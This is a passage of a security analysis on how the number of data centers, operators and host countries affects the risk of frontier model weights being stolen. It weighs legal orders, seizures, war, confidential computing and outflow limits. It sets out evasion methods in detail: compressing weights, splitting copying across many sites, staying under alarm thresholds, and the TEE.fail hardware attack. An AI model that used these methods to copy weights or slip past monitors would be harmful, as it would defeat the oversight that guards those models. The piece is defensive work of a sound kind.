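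That describes a legal duty but not how often anyone invokes it. In May 2026, Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told an inquiry by the lower house of the French parliament, also under oath, that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). De Bilbao added that a judge must first find probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a specific, serious crime. Microsoft has a commercial interest in reassuring French customers, and the statement about past disclosures doesn't cover private companies such as AI developers.

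The wording of the law could cover model weights. The text on govinfo includes a provision on material that a provider holds for a customer solely to store or process it, and a developer that rents servers seems to be such a customer. But prosecutors use the law to get evidence of crimes, and weights seldom prove a crime, except perhaps in a case about the theft of a model. The law also adds little risk for an American developer, because the US government can serve an order on the developer at home. It matters more to a European developer that rents from an American operator.

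Intelligence laws apply even when no crime is suspected. Richard (2025) describes two American examples in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' personal data from US-based cloud providers without a warrant, even if the servers are abroad. Executive Order 12333 authorizes intelligence collection abroad, including electronic surveillance and bulk data collection.

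France has a certificate, SecNumCloud, for cloud operators that foreign laws cannot reach. Two French companies, Orange and Capgemini, created Bleu, which runs Microsoft's technology, and the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS, with no vote or veto. Richard reports that certified services cost about 25 to 40% more than the same provider's uncertified ones. This arrangement suits a French ministry worried about American orders. It would not protect an American developer from French orders, because the developer would be paying extra to put its weights with an operator that answers only to France.

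### Secret orders

Britain can require telecommunications operators to design their services so that they can help when a warrant arrives. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister imposes this requirement through a technical capability notice, with the approval of a judicial commissioner. The notice doesn't itself demand any particular data, but it can cover the operator's equipment and require the operator to remove encryption that it has applied itself.

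The government seems to have used this power on Apple in January 2025. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys for a user's stored files on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the files. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, The Washington Post revealed in February that Britain had ordered Apple to maintain access to the data of users anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain a few weeks later. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* suggests that this effectively satisfied the order. But Computer Weekly reports that a court document, based on facts the parties agreed to assume, describes the order as covering everything users store on iCloud, not just the files protected by the withdrawn feature.

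In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Britain had replaced the order with one aimed at British users, and the tribunal dismissed Apple's case because circumstances had changed. Apple filed a new claim in 2026. Privacy International, a campaign group with its own case against the secrecy of these notices, expected a hearing in December.

Moving the data to another country would not have helped Apple with the first order, because it applied to users everywhere. The location of a site can still matter, because the rules on enforcement are narrower than the rules on who can receive a notice. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, courts can enforce a notice against someone outside Britain only if it relates to intercepting communications or to records of who communicated with whom. Notices can also support warrants for equipment interference (official hacking), which seems the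 closest fit for copying a stored model, but courts can enforce those notices only against someone in Britain. On this reading, setting up a British company to run a site there exposes an operator to enforcement in a way that making a website available in Britain does not.

The same Act forbids the recipient, and anyone who works for it, from revealing a notice's existence without the minister's permission. Even if a developer's contract obliges its cloud company to report every government request, the company could not lawfully report this one. Secrecy also weakens the evidence about c. The public knows of the order to Apple because someone leaked it, so the lack of any known order for model weights is only slight evidence that no government has issued one.

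### Orders served on employees

A government can also go directly to the operator's staff. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which Richard quotes, requires citizens as well as companies to support, assist and cooperate with the intelligence services and to keep their secrets. Article 10 provides for the services to work both inside and outside the country. An earlier French inquiry feared that the two articles together could lead Chinese companies to hand over foreigners' personal data.

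Article 7 applies to Chinese citizens wherever they live, so the number of sites in China is a poor measure of exposure to it. A legal duty doesn't show how a particular engineer abroad would respond, and a government can put pressure on someone without any law, for instance through their family. The British gag also covers employees, so if the government asks an operator's British staff to carry out a notice, they cannot tell colleagues in another country why they are changing a server.

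The two-person rule gives little protection against a government that can order both people to approve. If the second approver lives in another country and answers to a different government, both governments have to act. If, for illustration, each government has a 0.3% chance of ordering such a theft in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that both do is about one in 100,000. That figure covers only thefts that need approval, and a government that controls the building may not need it.

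### Which powers would reach weights

Most of the public debate about foreign clouds concerns personal records. Richard's third example is India's 2023 data protection law, which makes anyone who processes personal data hand it to the state when security or public order requires it. Model weights are not ordinarily personal data, so this law is not a reason to count India as a threat to them.

| Law | Purpose | Could it reach weights? |
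|---|---|---|
| US CLOUD Act | Evidence for criminal cases | The wording may allow it, but the purpose seldom fits |
| US surveillance law, Section 702 | Foreign intelligence | Doubtful, if it covers only personal data |
| UK capability notices | Readiness to carry out warrants | Possibly, if the host counts as a telecommunications operator |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Intelligence work in general | Yes, since the duty to assist has no limit by type of data |
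| India's data protection law | State access to personal data | No |

The last column is an interpretation of current laws, since no court is publicly known to have ruled on an order for a frontier model's weights. A data center may run for decades, and a government that comes to see AI models as strategic assets can pass a new law or use emergency powers after the developer has moved in. An estimate of c should therefore depend at least as much on how the government treats foreign companies and how independent its courts are as on the current wording of its statutes.

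### Seizure and covert entry

Police can seize a server for reasons unrelated to the model on it. In June 2011, the FBI raided a data center in Reston, Virginia, while investigating one customer of a hosting company, and took equipment that other customers were using.

Whether a government can read model weights it has seized depends on where the encryption keys are. A server's memory loses its contents when it loses power, so police who unplug a machine and take it away get only the stored file, which the developer should have encrypted. In Britain, section 49 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, *Notices requiring disclosure*, covers protected information that officials have obtained by seizing or searching property. It lets them demand that someone make the information readable or, in some cases, hand over the key.

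If only employees in another country hold the key, local staff cannot comply with an order to hand over usable weights, even if they want to. Richard cites the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, for the view that encryption does not protect enough against foreign laws, notably because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too. A developer can avoid this problem for a stored file by holding the key itself, but a running server must have usable weights in its memory. Officials who take over a building with the power still on are therefore in a much stronger position than those who remove the racks.

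A state service might prefer to gain access secretly. In October 2013 The Washington Post reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had secretly tapped the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centers outside the United States. Google was then encrypting its links, a project it had sped up that year. The taps gave the agencies traffic from many data centers at once without having to enter any of them.

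The host country's intelligence service has advantages that foreign spies lack. It can send people in as fire inspectors, open a shipment of servers at customs, or ask the police to ignore an alarm. These methods work at any site in the country, which is another reason to treat them as part of c. They don't all scale, however. An operation to tamper with one machine may take months, and a service that has prepared one site gains nothing more by preparing a second.

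### Loss of control in war

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another strike near a site in Bahrain damaged equipment there. Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli attack on it. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that Amazon admitted on September 15 that some customers' data were permanently lost. Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of buildings far enough apart that one accident should not disable two. Amazon could not restore one of the three zones in the UAE. In Bahrain, the damage affected several zones, and all data stored only in that region were lost. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, gives the same account from Amazon's status page.

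The episode shows that one war can disable sites in two countries, so some risks have to be assessed across countries rather than one country at a time. It is much weaker evidence about theft. Amazon reported destroyed data, and destroying a copy of a model does not expose its weights. The developer still has the master copy, and fire and power cuts clear the memory of the servers they hit. The risk of theft comes afterwards, when guards have left, firefighters and contractors are walking through the halls, and somebody has to account for every storage drive in the rubble.

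An army that captures a working data center is a greater threat than a drone that destroys one. Developers may get some warning. According to de Bilbao's testimony to the Assemblée nationale, Microsoft warned Ukraine in 2022 that its computer systems were at risk of destruction and organized the transfer of its data and critical services to data centers elsewhere in Europe. Removing weights is easier because the developer has other copies and only needs to delete the local ones and stop releasing keys to that country. But it must act while it still controls the machines, and it is hard to decide in time to shut down a region with paying customers because of a warning.

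In war too, adding countries protects uptime but makes secrecy harder to keep. Suppose each country has a 1% yearly chance of an event that shuts down every site in it. With sites in two countries whose risks are independent, the chance of losing all service falls to 0.01%. A third country reduces it to one in a million, and a tenth makes no practical difference. But each country adds its own c to the risk of theft. Two or three countries give a developer nearly all the available protection against war, as long as they are not neighbours in the same conflict. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering putting data centers underground, which would also make them harder to enter.

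### Large sites in the Gulf and Norway

The Gulf states are nonetheless among the most ambitious hosts. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. That same month, Saudi Arabia founded an AI company, Humain, under the state's Public Investment Fund.

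In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and Humain of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but its announcement did not list them. American officials' main stated worry about Gulf sales has been that China would get the chips or be able to use them. Rules to prevent this are useful, but a host could obey all of them and still copy a model.

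Who runs the site probably matters more for weights. If Stargate UAE works as announced, the Emirati government would have to get past employees of two American companies, which could refuse, object in Washington or switch the machines off. At a site that Humain runs, the Saudi state owns the operator. The operator's risk and the country's risk are then nearly the same risk, so adding them would count it twice. That risk may still be large, because a state-owned operator is less likely to resist an order.

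OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025. Nscale, a British company, and Aker, a Norwegian one, were to own the site near Narvik jointly, with OpenAI as a customer. The site would be exposed to three governments, because it is in Norway, Nscale is subject to British orders, and OpenAI is subject to American ones. Norway is a NATO member, and few people would consider it likely to steal model weights.

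### The American rule that tied exports to weight security

US law was briefly going to set conditions for keeping weights abroad. On January 15, 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule (FR Tracker, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025) created a new category of controlled export, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose weights the developer has not published. BIS's stated reasons included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

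According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best published one. Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could still send weights to most of the world without a licence, but they could store the weights of the most advanced American models abroad only under stringent security conditions.

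According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, companies had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* adds that the official in charge told staff not to enforce it. The conditions on weights therefore lapsed before companies had to follow them.

Formal repeal of the rule then took a year and a half. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that the original had still not been formally repealed in the middle of the year. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that a notice published in November formally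 repealed it.

That month's new rule covers chips and, according to BIS (2026), aims to stop companies from getting around export limits by using data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for buyers with American headquarters or an American parent. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that include the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

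The exclusion may unintentionally affect the security of weights. It makes it easier for American operators than for local ones to build in those five countries, and an American operator puts a company between the host government and the model. But it also makes it easier to open sites in five more countries, where the only conditions on protecting weights are now those the developer and the operator agree between themselves.

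### Encrypted memory and remote attestation

Confidential computing tries to prevent the host from reading what is inside a running server. If it succeeds, it matters less who owns the building or what orders the owner receives. The processor encrypts the data it keeps in main memory, so someone who controls the operating system or removes a memory module sees only scrambled data. Remote attestation also lets someone far away verify that the chip is genuine and is running approved software.

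A developer using them would store the encrypted weights in the host country and keep the decryption key at home. When a server starts, its processor produces a statement of its hardware and software and signs it with a secret key that only a genuine chip should have. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the statement with a list of approved software. If both checks pass, it sends the decryption key over a connection that only the protected program can read. An operator that receives a secret order can then truthfully answer that it has no usable weights to hand over.

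This works well against orders that ask a company to use the access it already has, but less well against physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix published TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000 and placed it between a server's processor and its memory to observe the encrypted traffic. From that traffic they recovered secret keys, including keys that sign attestations, from Intel and AMD processors with up-to-date protections. They also showed that forged attestations could undermine the assurance from Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies partly on the processor beside the accelerator. Two attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked on an older type of memory.

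Intel and AMD do not design these features to stop physical attacks of this kind. That is defensible for a bank that rents servers from a reputable cloud company, but a poor fit for weights held in a country whose government might be the attacker, because that government can give its technicians time, privacy and a legal excuse to open the machine.

A stolen attestation key could also make the host country irrelevant. If the developer's key service accepts any genuine chip, a thief can buy the same processor, attack it at home, and pose as one of the developer's servers. The thief would still need the encrypted file and a way to reach the service. A developer can largely prevent this by recording which individual chips are in its fleet and rejecting all others. The thief then has to get access to one of those chips, so the risk again depends on which buildings and countries they are in. Cameras,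 sealed racks and sensors that cut the power when someone opens a case would all help, but local people install and monitor most of them.

Confidential computing should therefore lower c a good deal where the threat is secret orders and ordinary seizures, but much less where the host is prepared to tamper with hardware. If, for illustration, orders and seizures made up three quarters of a 0.3% country risk, and the technology stopped 90% of those thefts and none of the others, the country risk would fall to about 0.1%. Ten countries would then add roughly 1% instead of 3%.

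### Whether an allied government would steal a model

Many people would say these concerns are misplaced when the host is an ally. Allied governments want data centers for the investment, tax revenue and access to AI, and they rely on the United States for chips, intelligence and often defense. A government caught copying an American company's model could lose all of these. It can also buy access to the model like any other customer, so it doesn't need to risk stealing it.

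A host government that weighs only gains and losses will steal the weights if the gain is larger than the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss from exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that exposure would cost the host $50 billion. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the theft has to be worth more than $10 billion, but if the chance is 5%, it has to be worth only more than $2.5 billion. Placing identical copies in more countries may lower the chance of exposure, because investigators would have more suspects. The developer could make small changes to the weights in each country's copy so that a leaked one is traceable, but a thief who expects this can try to disguise the file, and a government that only runs the model in secret may never leak it.

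Allies have a mixed record. Britain, one of the United States' closest allies, served a secret order on Apple. The Record cites a Financial Times report that the first version also sought American citizens' data, which appears to contradict an agreement between the two countries. Donald Trump compared the order to something one hears about in China. Britain later narrowed it, which supports the idea that allies have a lot to lose, but only after a leak had made the order public. An allied intelligence service also worked with the US government to tap Google's links.

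Both cases involved communications, though, which intelligence services exist to collect. Neither government is known to have used these powers to take an American company's main product. That is a fair reason to give a close ally a much smaller c than a rival, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but the difference may not be permanent. A model that can find flaws in other countries' cryptography or break into their networks is more useful to an intelligence service than an ordinary trade secret. Developers also now offer some of their strongest models by invitation only, so an ally without an invitation cannot buy access and has more to gain from theft than an ally with one.

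Deterring the host government also does not deter other governments. A third country's spies may find it easier to enter a data center in a small allied state than one in Virginia, and they would probably want the host to be blamed.

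## From access to a stolen copy: how fleet size affects time and detection

A spy who gets into a data center or its servers still has to get the weights out. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that the weights can leave only physically or through the internet connection. The 2,000-gigabyte model in the earlier example would take about 27 minutes to copy over an unrestricted link of 10 gigabits per second. A daily cap on outgoing data can stretch this to weeks and give somebody time to notice.

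### The time and detection model

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model an intruder who already controls a server and can read its weights. Let M be the size of the model and B the outflow per day that the thief can use, which is less than the total because most of the traffic is real answers to real customers. Let c be the fraction of the model's size that remains after the thief compresses it. (The paper calls c a reduction, but its formula multiplies by it.) The number of days needed is

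T = cM/B

If the company has a chance d of detecting the theft on any given day, the thief finishes undetected with probability

(1 − d)^T

Brown and colleagues apply this to a model like GPT-4, which they assume has 1.8 trillion weights (3,600 gigabytes). They set d at 0.1% and c at 1/32. The table shows the formulas' results for these inputs and the highest usable outflow they consider for each kind of service.

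| What the service sends users | Usable outflow per day | Days at full size | Success | Days if compressed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 | 0.2% | 188 | 83% |
| Text and images | 31 GB | 118 | 89% | 3.7 | 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 607 GB | 5.9 | 99.4% | 0.2 | over 99.9% |

The second row illustrates the paper's main claim, that compression can cut the time from months to days. What the service sends matters even more than compression, so Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the programs that produce images and sound. The servers with the valuable weights would then send out only text.

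The value of d is a pessimistic guess. At 0.1% a day, the company would take almost three years on average to notice. If d were 5%, the thief in the second row would succeed 0.2% of the time without compression and 83% of the time with it.

### How far a model can shrink

A model compressed for serving still has to run fast. A thief can compress the weights more aggressively, accepting a damaged copy and repairing it later with further training. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, by Brown and Mazeika, claimed reductions of up to 16 times. The 2026 paper, a later version of that work, raises this to between 16 and 100 times.

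The experiments used two small models. One of them, Qwen2-1.5B, has 1.5 billion weights and scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It was then compressed from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, a reduction of about 14 times, though the paper gives 16. After repair, the compressed model scored 54.9%. It was also noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, so the paper's phrase "minimal trade-offs" understates the loss.

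The larger Qwen2-7B did worse, possibly because it received only a twentieth as much repair training. Its score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% with a sevenfold reduction, and to 48.5% with a reduction of about 11 times.

The 100-fold figure is an extrapolation. When Brown and colleagues compressed Llama-3-70B by a factor of 160, the restored weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they didn't have the resources to test how well the model still worked. Larger models compressed with less error in their experiments, so frontier models may shrink further than small ones. But companies often already serve models at 4 or 8 bits per weight, and going from 4 bits to 1.15 reduces the size by a factor of only 3.5. I would plan for about a tenfold reduction and treat 100-fold as possible but untested.

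### Copying through many sites at once

Brown and colleagues consider one service and don't address how many sites it has. The extension below is a new derivation from their formula, and nobody has tested it against real intrusions.

Suppose an intruder has access to k sites, perhaps through a stolen signing key, and copies a different part of the model from each. The sites hold identical copies of the model, so the parts fit together. If every site allows the same outflow, the theft takes T/k days instead of T.

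If each site independently has a chance d of noticing on any given day, and an alarm at one site stops the theft everywhere, the chance that no site notices on a given day is (1 − d)^k. Over T/k days, the thief's chance of success is

((1 − d)^k)^(T/k) = (1 − d)^T

The thief gains nothing by using more sites, because the theft takes the same number of site-days and each site-day gives defenders another chance to notice it.

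But suppose that detection depends on one central team, whose daily chance of noticing is d however many sites are involved. The thief then succeeds with probability

(1 − d)^(T/k)

which rises with k. The table assumes, for illustration, that copying through one site takes 120 days and that d is 2%. The fourth column adds a two-day delay between a local alarm and the moment somebody cuts the connections.

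| Sites used at once | Days needed | Success, local alarms | Success, local alarms with delay | Success, one central team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 8.9% | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| 4 | 30 | 8.9% | 10% | 55% |
| 12 | 10 | 8.9% | 14% | 82% |
| 50 | 2.4 | 8.9% | 67% | 95% |

Because of the delay, an alarm in the last two days of the theft comes too late. With 60 sites, the whole theft takes two days, so even perfect alarms would not stop it.

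More sites can therefore raise the shared risk q, even if they don't make it easier to break in. Suppose intruders gain access to the whole fleet at the earlier rough rate of 3.3% a year. With a central team and the values above, the yearly risk of theft is 0.3% if the company has one site and 2.7% if it has 12.

These results depend on d staying the same however much the thief copies, which Brown and colleagues list as a limitation of their model. If the chance of an alarm is proportional to the amount copied, it depends only on the total, so going slower or using more sites doesn't help the thief. But many alarms ignore anything below a threshold. Suppose each site's alarm ignores up to 5 gigabytes a day of unexplained traffic. A thief who stays just below that needs 400 days to copy 2,000 gigabytes through one site, but about 33 days through 12 sites and 8 days through 50.

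An alarm on the fleet's total traffic works much better than local alarms, though the thief would still need less time than with one site. If normal fluctuations at different sites are independent, they partly cancel out, so the threshold has to rise only with the square root of the number of sites. With 12 sites, the threshold would be about 17 gigabytes a day and the thief would need 115 days. With 50 sites, it would be about 35 gigabytes a day and the thief would need 57 days.

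### Setting limits for the whole fleet

Unlike an alarm, a hard limit on outgoing data works even if nobody notices an attack. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) observe in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, no attacker can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it. But a company with many data centers has to add up their limits to find the most an attacker could steal.

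Suppose, again for illustration, that a model is 2,000 gigabytes without compression, customers need 120 gigabytes of answers a day in total, and the thief can use the whole allowance.

| Sites and limits | Fleet total per day | Days through one site | Days through all sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sites, 10 GB each | 120 GB | 200 | 17 |
| 24 sites, 10 GB each | 240 GB | 200 | 8 |
| 24 sites, 5 GB each | 120 GB | 400 | 17 |

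If a company goes from 12 sites to 24 and gives each new site the same outbound data limit as the old ones, a thief with access to every site needs half as long to copy the weights. If it instead divides the original total limit among all 24 sites, that thief needs as long as before, and a thief with access to only one site needs twice as long. This is one of the few ways adding sites can make weights safer, but it works only if the new sites share existing demand instead of bringing in new customers.

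Each site needs some spare upload allowance so it can take over when a neighbouring site fails. The company could let sites borrow allowance from one another under a fixed total, but an intruder who controlled the borrowing system could raise every limit. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) suggests outgoing cables that physically can't carry more than a modest amount of data, which would be a good backstop.

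Customer demand for text determines whether any limit can be low enough. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, guesses that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so a thief could send out the whole model in one day under a limit set at normal traffic. A reader of the post estimated 1 to 10 terabytes a day for each data center, and the same range for the size of a model. If that is right, a thief in ten data centers might need only hours. Another reader objected that using the full limit for a day would leave customers without answers, which someone would surely notice. By Rinberg's figures, a thief who used a tenth of the traffic would need ten days.

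The company can also compress its answers. Rinberg and colleagues used specially tuned models to compress ordinary chat text to about 9% of its size without losing any of it. This would allow a limit about ten times lower, so the theft would take ten days instead of one. But if the thief can compress the weights as much as Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, it would take about 17 hours.

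Redwood Research estimated about a 25% chance that limits could cheaply force attackers to break physical security, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. In May 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as more experimental than its other controls. It hoped eventually to make them low enough that even an intruder who had compromised much of its systems would struggle to take the weights before being noticed.

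The same document lists controls that outside partners must have when they host Anthropic's models, such as audit logs and protections against insiders. The list doesn't include limits on outflow, but it is not exhaustive, so partners may have them anyway. A limit on the whole fleet's total outflow is of little use unless every operator enforces its share and reports its traffic to the developer.

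### Checking that answers are genuine

Lower limits eventually interfere with service to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce what a thief can do with the traffic that is still allowed. The method, inference verification, checks whether the model really produced the outgoing answers.

A language model chooses each token partly at random, and a number called a seed determines the random choices. The company records each question, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server then reruns a random sample of the questions on the same model with the same seeds and compares the answers. An unaltered answer should match except for small differences in how chips round numbers. An intruder who changes answers has to stay within those differences or risk detection.

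In tests on four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, the best published result left a thief less than 0.5% of the capacity they would otherwise have. In the paper's example, this lengthens a theft from about one day to more than 200. But the calculation assumes the weights can't be compressed. If a thief could compress them 14-fold, 200 days would become about 14.

The paper argues that the method requires little extra computation, but it doesn't measure how much in a working service. The argument is plausible because the trusted server can check a whole answer at once, typically three to ten times faster than writing it, and needs to check only a sample of answers. If 1% of answers are altered, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered answer.

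A larger fleet needs more checks. If the thief alters 1% of the answers at only one of 50 equally busy sites, 0.02% of the fleet's traffic is altered, and the company needs about 23,000 checks for the same confidence. That is still very few for a service with millions of users. However, finding one altered answer may not be enough to recognise a theft, because honest answers also raise false alarms. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, while its main text gives 0.01%. Checking a trillion tokens would produce up to 10 billion false alarms at the first rate and 100 million at the second. Somebody has to decide how to combine the alarms, and if each site combines only its own, a thief can again spread the theft so that each site sees only a small part of it.

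Differences between machines may also weaken the method. When the researchers sent one question to a hosted OpenAI model 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers diverged at about 5% of the points compared, versus 0.2% for a smaller model on the researchers' own hardware. Theft would probably be harder to detect in a fleet with several kinds of chips than in a uniform one, unless the company checks each answer on the same kind of chip that produced it.

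The trusted server needs its own copy of the weights, which adds another place to attack. But it has to send out little more than a verdict on each answer, so its limit on outgoing data can be extremely low. The method also assumes that the intruder can't alter the records, predict which answers will be checked, or take over the trusted server.

### When the weights leave another way

None of this helps if someone carries the weights out of the building. Brown and colleagues' analysis excludes insiders who can copy the weights to a portable drive, and Rinberg and colleagues' analysis excludes physical theft of the hardware. A 2,000-gigabyte drive fits in a pocket, so neither the network limit nor the size of the model delays the theft much. The same is true when police or soldiers seize running machines. For these thefts, the risk again depends on how many buildings hold the weights and how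 many people can enter them.

Encrypted backups are another exception. A thief who has already copied one from a less protected system only needs to get the decryption key out of the secure network, and the key is far too small for any limit on outflow to stop.

The company's own deliveries are also harder to limit. Each time it releases a new model, a central store may have to send 2,000 gigabytes to every site, which totals 24,000 gigabytes for 12 sites and 48,000 for 24. One extra copy equals a twelfth of the normal traffic for 12 sites and a twenty-fourth for 24, so a stolen copy is easier to miss in a larger fleet. A limit on volume is therefore a poor defence for that store, and the company would do better to restrict which machines can receive the files.

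## What each model says about opening another region

A company that is thinking of opening a region already has some chance of losing its weights, so it needs to know how much the region would add. If P is the present yearly risk and r is the yearly risk of a theft through the new region, the region adds

(1 − P) × r

When P is a few percent, the factor 1 − P makes almost no difference.

The region's own risk comes from its sites and from anything else it brings into the fleet for the first time. With s sites,

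r = 1 − (1 − p)^s (1 − a)(1 − c)(1 − t)

where a, c and t are the yearly risks from a new operator, a new country and a new type of software. If the fleet already has the operator, country or software, that term is zero, because P already includes its risk.

For a fleet of ten sites with an own-site risk of 0.1% each and a shared risk of 2%, the combined formula gives a P of about 3.0%. The table shows the effect of adding a region of three more such sites, using the earlier values of 0.5% for an operator, 0.3% for a country, and 1% for a kind of chip with its software. All these values are illustrative.

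| What the region brings besides its three sites | Region's own risk | Points added | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.30% | 0.29 | 3.3% |
| New country | 0.60% | 0.58 | 3.6% |
| New country and operator | 1.10% | 1.06 | 4.0% |
| New country, operator and software | 2.08% | 2.02 | 5.0% |

The same three buildings add 0.29 percentage points to the annual risk of theft in the first row and 2.02 in the last. If a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, as in the earlier example, the new region would have to earn at least $29 million a year to be worth opening in the first case and $202 million in the last. This assumes that the new region attracts its own attacks and leaves the older sites as exposed as before.

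### Three rules for one fleet

An eleventh site like the other ten adds about 0.1 percentage points to the total risk. An eleventh site with an own-site risk of 3% adds about 2.9 points, which nearly doubles the total. Halving the shared risk lowers the total by about 1.0 point, as much as ten ordinary sites add.

Someone who believed in only one of the models would weigh these options differently. If thieves exploit only weaknesses specific to each site, the company should cap the number of sites. If they get in only through shared systems, it should spend its money on the control plane, keys and release process, and expand freely. If they look for the easiest site, it should set a minimum security standard and admit any site that meets it.

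| Proposal | Separate failures | Shared causes | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add chips at an existing site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open an ordinary eleventh site | If there is room under the cap | Yes | If it meets the standard |
| Open a site with a 3% risk | No, it is as bad as 30 ordinary sites | Yes | No |
| Make the best site safer | Yes | No | No |
| Halve the shared risk | No | Yes | Only if no site is an easier target |

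The rules give the same answer only for the first row. A company that needs more capacity should expand its existing buildings before it opens new ones, provided it sets up the new servers like the old ones. Expanding isn't always possible. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that a connection to the power grid can take years in some parts of the United States, and that some counties have stopped new data center construction.

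The most dangerous advice in the table is to open the 3% site, because its own risk adds to the shared risk. A manager who has read about Storm-0558 and concluded that attackers use shared keys might well follow that advice.

A cap and spending on shared systems can partly replace each other. If the company will accept a total risk of at most 4%, it can run 20 ordinary sites, or 30 once it has halved the shared risk. The cap should apply to the total risk, because a limit of 20 sites would still allow the bad site.

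### Changing p and q tenfold

We can't tell from the incidents at cloud companies whether the yearly rate of fleet-wide access is 0.5% or 5%, and there is even less evidence about p. The next table therefore shows the results when each value is ten times smaller or larger. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| q | p | Total with ten sites | Added by an eleventh like them | Added by a 3% site | Saved by halving q |
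|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.10 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 20.8% | 0.08 | 2.4 | 9.9 |
| 2% | 0.01% | 2.1% | 0.01 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 1% | 11.4% | 0.89 | 2.7 | 0.90 |
| 0.2% | 1% | 9.7% | 0.90 | 2.7 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.01% | 20.1% | 0.01 | 2.4 | 10.0 |

The case for refusing the 3% site holds under every change, because the site adds between 2.4 and 3.0 percentage points of risk in each row. Refusing it matters less when q is 20%, but a company in that position has more urgent things to do than open any site.

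Whether it is better to limit sites or improve shared systems depends on the row. Halving q offsets the added risk of about 1,250 ordinary sites in the last row, but only a tenth of one site in the row above it. Expanding freely with ordinary sites is reasonable when p is 0.1% or less. When p is 1%, each new site adds about $90 million a year in expected losses, and the company should probably close sites.

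No developer knows p or q, so developers should start by keeping out bad sites, which requires being able to recognise them. Suppose one candidate site in 20 has a 3% annual risk and the rest have 0.1%. Without inspections, the average site has a risk of 0.245%. If inspectors catch four out of five bad sites and never reject a good one, the average falls to 0.13%. With a $10 billion loss, the inspections are worth about $11 million per site per year. Inspections that only check paperwork may catch none of the bad sites.

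### Official and expert advice on limiting copies

RAND (2024) does not set a maximum number of sites at any security level. At SL3, RAND recommends that companies store weights in "a small number of centrally managed locations", which may include separate copies for training, research and serving customers. Researchers can't make more copies on their own. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each copy to a new data center. RAND would let only 20 people make copies and give only 50 direct access on an isolated network.

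RAND's advice on cloud networks could restrict expansion more than any of this. At SL3, it calls for a network dedicated to sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud rather than the standard Amazon cloud. Amazon's *Regional availability by models* lists only two GovCloud regions, both in the United States. A developer that followed RAND's example literally could hardly serve the rest of the world from nearby sites.

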